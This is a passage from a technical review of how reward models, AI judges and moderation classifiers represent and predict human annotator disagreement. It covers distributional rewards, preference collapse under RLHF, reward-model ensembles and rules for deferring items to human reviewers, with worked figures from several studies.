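Pr(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other version, the categorical model, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced score levels, so it can also represent two separate camps.

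The researchers tested both on a dataset in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include the instruction for each pair, so the instruction was hidden context. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

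| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the level that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. A helpful but harmful response has a wide distribution, so this score is low. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, since the categorical model's average score did worse than a single score. The benefit came from using the spread, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so the test shows what such a reward model would encourage, but not how a chatbot trained with it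 would behave.

Pessimistic scoring lets the person who likes a response least veto it. This works well for screening out harmful content, but it would still rank the information about the Pell Grant, which has a pessimistic score of −1, below advice that everyone rates 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own mean-and-spread model on all the annotators' graded answers. It draws one score for each response and counts a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one of up to 1.5 as a slight preference and a larger one as a clear preference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and observed shares of these answers. The model picked the preferred response about as often as the Bradley–Terry model did, and its ROC AUC for identifying divided pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A categorical model reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is better than a single score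 but still closer to guessing (0.5) than to reliable detection.

### Why comparisons can't fix the spread

Fang and colleagues prove that plain comparisons don't determine the mean and the spread. Suppose two responses have means 0.36 apart and a standard deviation of 1 each. The formula gives 0.36/√2 = 0.25, so 60% of people prefer A. If the means are 3.6 apart and each standard deviation is 10, the result is the same. Predictions don't change when all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number, or when a constant is added to all the means.

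This would matter little if the same multiplier applied to every prompt, because one could still tell which responses divide people most. But annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ between prompts. With two responses per prompt, the data supply one vote share for four unknown numbers, a mean and a spread for each response. Whatever the model learns about spread therefore depends on patterns it carries over from one prompt to another. Graded answers contain more information, because multiplying everything by ten would make ties much rarer. That may be part of why Zhang and colleagues' version beat an otherwise similar model trained only on which response won.

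Fang and colleagues' remedy adds two fixed marks on the score scale, which they call anchors. For each response, the training data say whether it is above a lower threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a higher one τ₂, so the labels amount to "bad", "normal" or "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

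Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people rate a response above −1 while 16% rate it above 1. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If 60% rate a second response above −1 and 40% rate it above 1, its mean is also 0, but its standard deviation is about 4. People rate both responses as average overall, but they disagree much more about the second.

Fang and colleagues had no such judgments from people, so they took the anchor labels from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek models that graded each response on six qualities. When the 3B model was trained on MultiPref, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% with soft labels alone to 82.1% with Skywork's anchors. But Skywork scores 93.1% on that benchmark, so the smaller model may have improved by copying a better one. Giving an ordinary Bradley–Terry model the same outside scores would test this.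 The anchors added little where the model was already strong. The 8B model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.2% with a mean and spread but no anchors, and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them.

The source of the anchors also affects what the spread means. The theory requires the share of people who would put a response above each mark, but the experiments used one verdict per response from one outside model. The anchor part of the loss therefore trains the reward model to represent how hard that verdict is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

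### Scores without a fixed shape

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent the scores of a response that half the readers love and half dislike. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) removes this restriction by using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from a random score and removes noise from it in ten steps, guided by that list. Repeating this from 32 random starts gives 32 scores, whose histogram can have any shape.

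Their analysis of HelpSteer2 shows why the shape of the rating distribution might matter. Annotators' helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart on the five-level scale for 43% of responses, and formed separate clusters for 28%. Each response had only three to five ratings, so some of these clusters are due to chance.

The diffusion model matched people's helpfulness ratings better than a baseline that gave every response the dataset's average distribution (Wasserstein distance 0.80 against 1.03). On correctness, the model did better by the same measure (0.85 against 1.02) but worse by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.251 against 0.224). The model's scores formed separate groups for 63% of the responses that people had rated both very low and very high for helpfulness, but also for 38% of the responses on which people nearly agreed. Two peaks in the model's scores are therefore weak evidence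 that people split into two groups.

A chatbot trained with the diffusion model as its reward scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 71.5 for a chatbot trained with a single-score model that had learned from the same data. Wang and colleagues also tried using the spread of scores as well as the average. They subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average score before choosing among several responses, which improved their results by only a little, less than 0.4 points.

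One version of the model learns only from comparisons and doesn't use how the votes split. Its training targets always put the winner exactly one point above the loser, so even with a flexible output, the model can't learn to distinguish a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one.

### AI judges that report a share

Developers also use language models to judge which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues found that, with a standard judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on.

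Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to write down the share of people who would prefer response B. When they had ten votes per pair, they fine-tuned the model to write the observed share. When they had one vote per pair, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (q − y)²

where q is the share that the model wrote and y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer B, writing 60% earns 0.76 on average, while writing 100% earns 0.60. The reward therefore teaches the model to report the true share even though it sees a single vote for each pair. It also avoids the flaw in the majority-label reward from the SHALA-LLM experiments, which paid most for certainty.

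The table gives the mean squared error against the shares from ten votes, for two open models:

| Method | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's own probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each | 0.076 | 0.089 |

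Temperature scaling fits only one number, but as on the Instagram comments, it gave most of the improvement that the best method gave, about four fifths for Gemma and two thirds for Qwen. For Gemma, it also had the lowest expected calibration error of any method (0.083, against 0.088 for reinforcement learning). The untrained Qwen judge named the same winner only 65% of the time when the two responses swapped places. Temperature scaling can't change this figure, but reinforcement learning raised it to 90%.

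Li and colleagues conclude that 50,000 pairs with one vote each are worth more than 5,000 with ten. This fits the earlier argument for spreading votes over more items, but the two rows also differ in training method, so the result can't show that spreading the votes made the difference. A more basic problem is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash answering as a series of invented people, and language models imitate the spread of human opinion poorly, particularly on divisive items. The one test against real people used 1,000 pairs with three annotators each and checked only the majority label, which the trained Gemma judge matched 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%.

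A judge that takes both responses as input doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, so it could correctly predict all three shares in the earlier example with A, B and C, which is impossible with one score per response. But it doesn't score responses individually, so a developer using it for reinforcement learning has to choose what to compare each response with.

### How optimisation undoes calibration

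A reward model can predict people's votes perfectly and still produce a chatbot that ignores the minority. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β · D(π‖π₀)

Here π(y) is the chatbot's probability of giving response y, π₀ is the starting model, D is the KL divergence and β is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy:

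π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With two responses, the odds of answering A are the starting odds times exp(d/β). For a pair that splits people 60/40, the calibrated gap d is 0.405, and if the starting odds are equal, the results are:

| Penalty weight β | Odds of answering A | Chatbot's answers (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60 / 40 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69 / 31 |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98 / 2 |
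| 0 | infinite | 100 / 0 |

Only a weight of 1 preserves the split. Fang and colleagues used a weight of 0.02 in their experiments, for which the formula gives odds of over 600 million to one. In practice, training stops long before the odds become that extreme, but it moves them in that direction.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and points out that if 51% of people prefer one response, a chatbot trained without a penalty will always give that response. The starting model also adds bias. If it already answers A 80% of the time, then even at β = 1 the trained chatbot answers A with odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. This bias remains even when the reward is exactly right, so better reward models can't fix it. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

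Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety. The chatbot maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), and the best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives 60/40 whatever the starting model was. Without a starting model to stay close to, the chatbot could produce text that isn't language, so the practical version applies the rule only among responses that resemble natural language. The KL divergence between the chatbot's response probabilities and those implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT model. The match is still far from exact, and it was measured against the reward model's predictions rather than people's votes.

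A chatbot that copies the split can please fewer users than one that always gives the majority's preferred answer. If 60% of users prefer A, always answering A pleases 60% of them, while copying the split pleases only 52%. For the same reason, a model that always predicts the majority label agrees with a random annotator more often than another annotator does. Matching the split makes sense when variety is valuable in itself, as in creative writing, or when the chatbot is simulating a population. In Xiao and colleagues' example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain would need to know what share of customers wants each dish, so a chatbot that states the share would help it more than one that recommends the vegan dish 40% of the time.

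### Several reward models instead of one

A split in preferences can survive optimisation if it is represented by disagreement between several reward models instead of by the gap between two scores from one model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. For a 60/40 pair, five equally weighted models would be enough, with three scoring A higher and two scoring B higher. A developer then trains a separate chatbot on each model, and three chatbots settle on A and two on B, however strongly they are optimised.

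A set of reward models can also represent preferences that no single score can. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair. Three reward models, one for each ranking, match the two-thirds majorities exactly.

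Halpern and colleagues prove that a modest number of reward models is enough for approximate calibration. The argument resembles the one for small panels of annotators. If one could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people into k reward models, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points, however large the population. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for one prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

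Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. In experiments, the resulting sets of models had a lower squared error than the best possible single model that always picks one winner. That baseline is easy to beat, because such a model has an error of at least 0.16 on every 60/40 pair. A soft-label Bradley–Terry model would be harder to beat, because it can bring the error on a 60/40 pair to zero.

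Some models in the set could reflect views that nearly everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove the most extreme models with a limited loss of calibration, but the bound on that loss is loose. If the squared error starts at 0.01, the bound allows it to rise to about 0.12 when the developer removes models that disagree with a random person on well over 60% of pairs.

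Unlike jury learning, this method needs only vote shares, not a record of who gave which vote. Without that record, it can't recover real groups of people. Suppose half of annotators prefer short answers and half prefer answers with bullet points. The vote shares don't show whether these are the same people, so a set of reward models that combines the two preferences in the same models fits the data as well as a set that puts them in separate models.

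That limits how a developer can use the finished chatbots. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing a user answers from all of them, picking one at random for each request, or choosing the one that best fits what the user says they want. The first two work as long as the shares are correct. The third is riskier, because a chatbot that fits the user's taste in length may reflect someone else's taste in format.

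## Predicting disagreement and deferring to humans

A reward gap near zero can mean that two responses are equally good or that people are divided over them. A classifier's uncertainty is ambiguous too. Suppose a model gives a comment a 50% chance of being "moderate" and a 50% chance of being "severe". People may be evenly split on it, or everyone may agree that it's severe and the model can't distinguish it from similar comments that everyone calls moderate. Any moderator can correct the model when people agree, but when they are split, a moderator only adds one more opinion.

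A platform deciding when to involve people therefore has two things to predict: whether the model will be wrong, and whether people will disagree.

### Three ways to predict disagreement

The predictor that takes the least compute is the entropy of the model's predicted distribution. Any classifier provides it without extra training, but it can't distinguish between the two cases above.

A second method uses an annotator-specific model to predict many people's answers and measures how much the predictions differ. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does this for volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit. A language model reads a comment together with a code for one moderator and predicts that person's decision. The disagreement score is the chance that two randomly chosen moderators would decide differently. If the model predicts that 60 of 100 people would remove a comment,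 the score is about 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The training data must record who made each decision, but one decision per comment is enough, which suits moderation logs. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that such models are least accurate for people who often disagree with others, so the predicted spread may miss real dissent.

Koshy and colleagues first tested whether the system could pick out comments on which five annotators split three to two, using the 107,620 comments that Gordon and colleagues had used for jury learning. Its ROC AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.69 using predictions for 100 random annotators and 0.74 using predictions for the five who had labelled the comment. On a smaller and more realistic dataset, in which crowd workers applied one forum's rule against rudeness, it was 0.63. The system's accuracy there was 62%, the same as that of people who were paid a bonus for correctly guessing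 whether six others would largely agree. The published scores imply that about 39% of these comments were disputed, so always predicting agreement would have been right 61% of the time, almost as often as the people or the system.

The third method trains a model on disagreement itself. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, wanted to find patients whose doctors would disagree. Their target was the chance that two doctors give different grades:

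U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Their argument for predicting U directly is that doctors often know things the model doesn't, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have identical eye photographs. Doctors who know the first patient's history split 90/10 between "healthy" and "diseased", and doctors who know the second's split 10/90. Two doctors disagree with probability 0.18 in both cases. A classifier that sees only the photograph predicts the average, 50/50, which gives U = 0.5. A model trained directly on U predicts the right answer, 0.18. In general, the classifier's estimate is too high by the variance of the shares among items that look the same to it:

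U(E[p]) − E[U(p)] = Σₖ Var(pₖ)

In the example, each share is 0.4 away from its average, so the excess is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32.

Raghu and colleagues compared the methods on photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. Most photographs had one to three grades, and doctors disagreed on whether the patient needed a specialist in more than 20% of the photographs.

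| Method | ROC AUC for disagreement |
|---|---|
| Classifier's predicted distribution | 0.734 |
| The same, after extra training on photographs with several grades and temperature scaling | 0.766 |
| Model trained directly on disagreement | 0.781 |

Predicting disagreement directly worked better than using a classifier, but improving the classifier closed about two thirds of the gap. The direct models were also better at finding photographs on which individual doctors' grades differed from the diagnosis specialists agreed on after discussion. They ranked these photographs about as well as the grades of five doctors would, and the classifiers did about as well as the grades of four.

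Predicting disagreement directly from text requires several labels per item and doesn't predict which labels people will choose. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings (2026)* notes that such work is still scarce. General features of a text don't seem to be enough. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested six features, including length, rare words and surface errors, and found that only length had a significant association with human disagreement. The paper conjectures that a predictor needs information about where each task draws the line between its categories.

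### Does training on soft labels help?

Two studies of the entropy method seem to conflict. Singh and colleagues found that soft-label training more than doubled the correlation between model entropy and annotator entropy on ChaosNLI. Bisharat and colleagues found no such gain on Instagram comments.

| | ChaosNLI | Instagram severity |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per item | 100 | 5 |
| Correlation, majority-label training | 0.13 | 0.12 |
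| Correlation, soft-label training | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Singh and colleagues also report a rise from 0.35 to 0.49 on disputed CIFAR-10H photographs, with about 50 labels each, and a 24% rise on the politeness of emails, with about seven labels each. Bisharat and colleagues also tested detection, counting a comment as contested if no severity level had at least four of the five votes. The model's entropy identified contested comments with an AUC of 0.54. Calibrating the model raised its correlation only to 0.14 and left detection close to chance.

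The difference is smaller than it looks, because a correlation of 0.28 is also weak. If both entropies followed bell curves with correlation ρ, the AUC for finding the more disputed half of the items would be

1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(ρ/√2)

This gives about 0.55 for a correlation of 0.12 and about 0.63 for a correlation of 0.28. A project using Singh and colleagues' better model to find disputed sentence pairs would still make many mistakes.

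Having few votes per comment explains part of the remaining gap. Suppose half of all comments split people 60/40 and the other half 80/20, and a perfect model knows which is which. With five votes each, 42% of the 60/40 comments would get at least four matching votes and count as clear, while 26% of the 80/20 comments would count as contested. The perfect model would then have an AUC of only 0.66. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that noise in five votes weakens any correlation they could measure. Having few labels for training matters less, since Kohli got most of the improvement in correlation with five annotators per pair.

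The items and the model also matter. Singh and colleagues chose photographs spread as evenly as possible over ten levels of disagreement, and a wide range makes a correlation easier to see. About three quarters of the Instagram comments were contested, and how severe they seem can depend on relationships between users that the text doesn't reveal. Kohli's fully fine-tuned model reached a correlation of 0.65 on ChaosNLI, compared with Singh and colleagues' 0.28, so a stronger model may help more than a better target.

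No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. An easy way to test the first would be to score the ChaosNLI models again using only five random votes per pair. If the advantage of soft labels nearly vanished, we could conclude little about soft labels from the Instagram result.

### When to pass an item to a person

Deferral means that a model handles some items and passes the rest to people. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the rule that makes the fewest errors. Let η be the probability that the model's top label is correct, and h the probability that the person would give the correct label. The model should defer when

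h ≥ η

The rule compares the model with the person, so low model confidence alone isn't enough reason to defer. If using the person's time adds a penalty β, measured in errors, the condition for deferring becomes h − β ≥ η. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes such a penalty in its cost formula.

Mozannar and Sontag train one network to make both decisions by adding a "defer" output to its usual labels. For an item with correct label y and person's answer m, the loss is

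−log q_y − [m = y] · log q_defer

where the q values sum to one over all outputs, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose "moderate" is correct with probability 0.60 and "severe" with 0.40, and the person is right with probability 0.75. The loss is lowest when the three outputs are in those proportions, which gives 34%, 23% and 43%. "Defer" is the largest, so the item goes to the person, as the rule requires. Training both decisions together also lets a small network concentrate on the items that the person gets wrong.

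Under this rule, deferring to another annotator may not improve accuracy on subjective tasks, however divided people are. If the correct answer is whatever a random annotator would say, a model that always picks the more popular label is right at least as often as another annotator would be, as the earlier comparison of a model with one person showed. Deferral helps when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, or when the platform gives the reviewer the authority to decide.

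Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR-10H by drawing one human vote per photograph as the person's answer. The alternative method separately estimated how likely the model and the person were to be right, then compared the two estimates.

| System | Share the model kept | Accuracy on kept photographs | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0% | – | 95.2% |
| Separate estimates | 79% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
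| Trained to defer | 52% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Their method was 1.2 points more accurate, but it sent the person 48% of the photographs instead of 21%, so the table can't show which system is better for the same amount of human work.

On tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language or neither, with simulated reviewers, the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.9% and 92.4%. Deferral also increased bias against tweets in African-American English. The classifier alone wrongly flagged these tweets more often than others, by 22.6 percentage points. For a simulated reviewer equally accurate on both kinds, the gap was 3 points. When the separate-estimates method combined the classifier with this reviewer, the gap grew to 44.9 points. A platform therefore has to check the combined system for bias, not just each part.

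### Accuracy at a fixed budget

To compare methods fairly, one can rank all items by a score, such as the model's uncertainty, and send the top 10% to people, then the top 20%, and so on. One can then plot accuracy against the share sent. The better ranking has higher accuracy at the share the platform's budget allows.

Bisharat and colleagues compared ranking the Instagram comments by the model's confidence, by the entropy of the five human votes, and by a combination of the two. No real system would have the human votes in advance. The figures are the model's accuracy against the majority label on the comments it kept.

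| Ranking | 30% sent to people | 50% sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Entropy of the human votes | 75.0% | – |
| Both combined | 77.2% | 82.8% |

At 30%, people's votes could not replace the model's confidence, and adding the votes to it gained only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The model's error rate was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones, but three quarters of the comments were contested, so knowing that a comment was contested did little to narrow the search for errors.

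The three-point gain at 50% is misleading because removing the disputed comments also removes the least reliable majority labels. Suppose half of a platform's comments split people 60/40 and the other half 95/5, and the model always picks the more popular label. The majority label for each comment comes from five annotators, and one person reviews each deferred comment.

| Who decides | Accuracy on comments the model keeps | Accuracy on all comments |
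|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 84% | 84% |
| One person decides each 60/40 comment | 99.9% | 77% |

The model's decisions are the same in both rows. Its accuracy rises because the majority labels of the comments it keeps almost always match the popular answer. The whole system gets worse by this measure, because one person matches the vote of five others on only 54% of the 60/40 comments, while the model matches it on 68%. Bisharat and colleagues raise this objection to their own result and treat 30% as the realistic budget. A full comparison would also include the accuracy of the human decisions.

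### Uncertainty and the cost of mistakes

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but a platform may consider some worse than others. Suppose the platform assigns a loss of 5 to missing a severe comment, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to human review. Suppose also that it accepts the reviewer's decision as final.

| Share who would say "severe" | Chance that two people disagree | Cheapest automatic cost | Saving from review |
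|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 17% | 28% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 42% | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Human review reduces expected loss most near 17%, the threshold at which leaving a comment up and removing it have the same expected loss. Review doesn't reduce the loss at 50%, where people disagree most, because removing the comment already has a low expected loss there.

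*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) used the same costs to test a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments. The data include the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. The model gave a probability that each comment was toxic and answered narrower questions, such as whether it contained a threat or an insult. Its uncertainty on the main question was useless for finding the quarter of comments with the most disagreement (AUC 0.46), but the average entropy of its answers to six narrower questions had an AUC of 0.75. For reducing costs, uncertainty on the main question beat random selection, while the six-question average was hardly better than random.

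The model's poor calibration explains much of this. When it gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, only about 49% of annotators on average called the comment toxic, so it was most certain where people were split. Yadav might therefore have been able to identify the disputed comments from recalibrated probabilities, without extra questions, but used those probabilities to compare costs and not to detect disagreement. The success on costs was also partly luck, because a raw score of 50% corresponded to about 24% of annotators calling a comment toxic, which happens to be near the 17% threshold. Yadav recommends that a platform with calibrated probabilities rank comments by the expected cost of the best automatic action, min(5p, 1 − p).

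The six-question signal may not carry over to other tasks. On a hate speech dataset, its AUC fell to 0.52. The uncertainty of some specialised toxicity classifiers could be used to identify disputed comments without extra questions, with an AUC of up to 0.77 on a smaller sample. However, the best of these classifiers had been trained on the same collection of comments.

### What to do with a flagged item

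When a platform collects more opinions on flagged items, the most disputed items don't always benefit most. Koshy and colleagues simulated a panel of three moderators drawn from each comment's five annotators. On a comment that split the five three to two, the panel matches the majority 70% of the time, compared with 60% for one moderator. On a four-to-one comment, the panel always matches the majority, compared with 80% for one moderator, so the gain is twice as large.

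Sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement to panels exposed more disagreements than random selection but hardly made decisions more consistent. Choosing the comments on which the first moderator's decision differed most from the predicted majority worked better for consistency. Once panels had reviewed about 30% of comments, decisions were nearly as consistent as if panels had reviewed every comment. On the smaller dataset, this took about 60%.

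Extra opinions on a heavily disputed item are most useful when the project wants to measure the disagreement or when discussion could find a correct answer. In one of Raghu and colleagues' examples, doctors all gave one photograph the same grade but disagreed widely on the grade for another. After specialists discussed the cases, they gave both photographs the same diagnosis.

Asking the user to clarify makes sense when the user has the missing information. For example, if a chatbot predicts that people will disagree about whether a 53-word or a 356-word answer is better, it can ask which length the user wants. Asking won't help when people understand a comment the same way but disagree about how offensive it is. Someone who wrote an insult also has a reason to give a misleading answer.

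Bisharat and colleagues recommend that platforms use the model's confidence to choose which comments moderators see, and then show moderators the predicted distribution of labels instead of a single label. They tested only the model's predictions and say it is not yet known whether showing the distribution improves decisions, since it could bias moderators as easily as inform them.

Koshy and colleagues gave six moderators a display predicting how each member of a team would decide. Five said it affected when they asked for a panel, and three said it didn't change their own view of whether to remove a comment. They most often considered a panel when the predictions contradicted their own decision, and only two mentioned considering one because the team looked split. These are self-reports from six people, and the study didn't measure whether their decisions improved.

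In a crowd experiment in *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news by political leaning, then saw GPT's answer with a brief explanation and could change theirs. Agreement among them rose from 0.20 to 0.29. If moderators respond in the same way, showing them a single label could hide some of the disagreement that the platform wants to find. The experiment did not test whether showing a split works better. To find out, a trial could randomly assign moderators to see the split, a single label or neither, and record their decisions before and after. Bisharat and colleagues suggest including moderators from different backgrounds, because they may differ about severity just as the annotators do.
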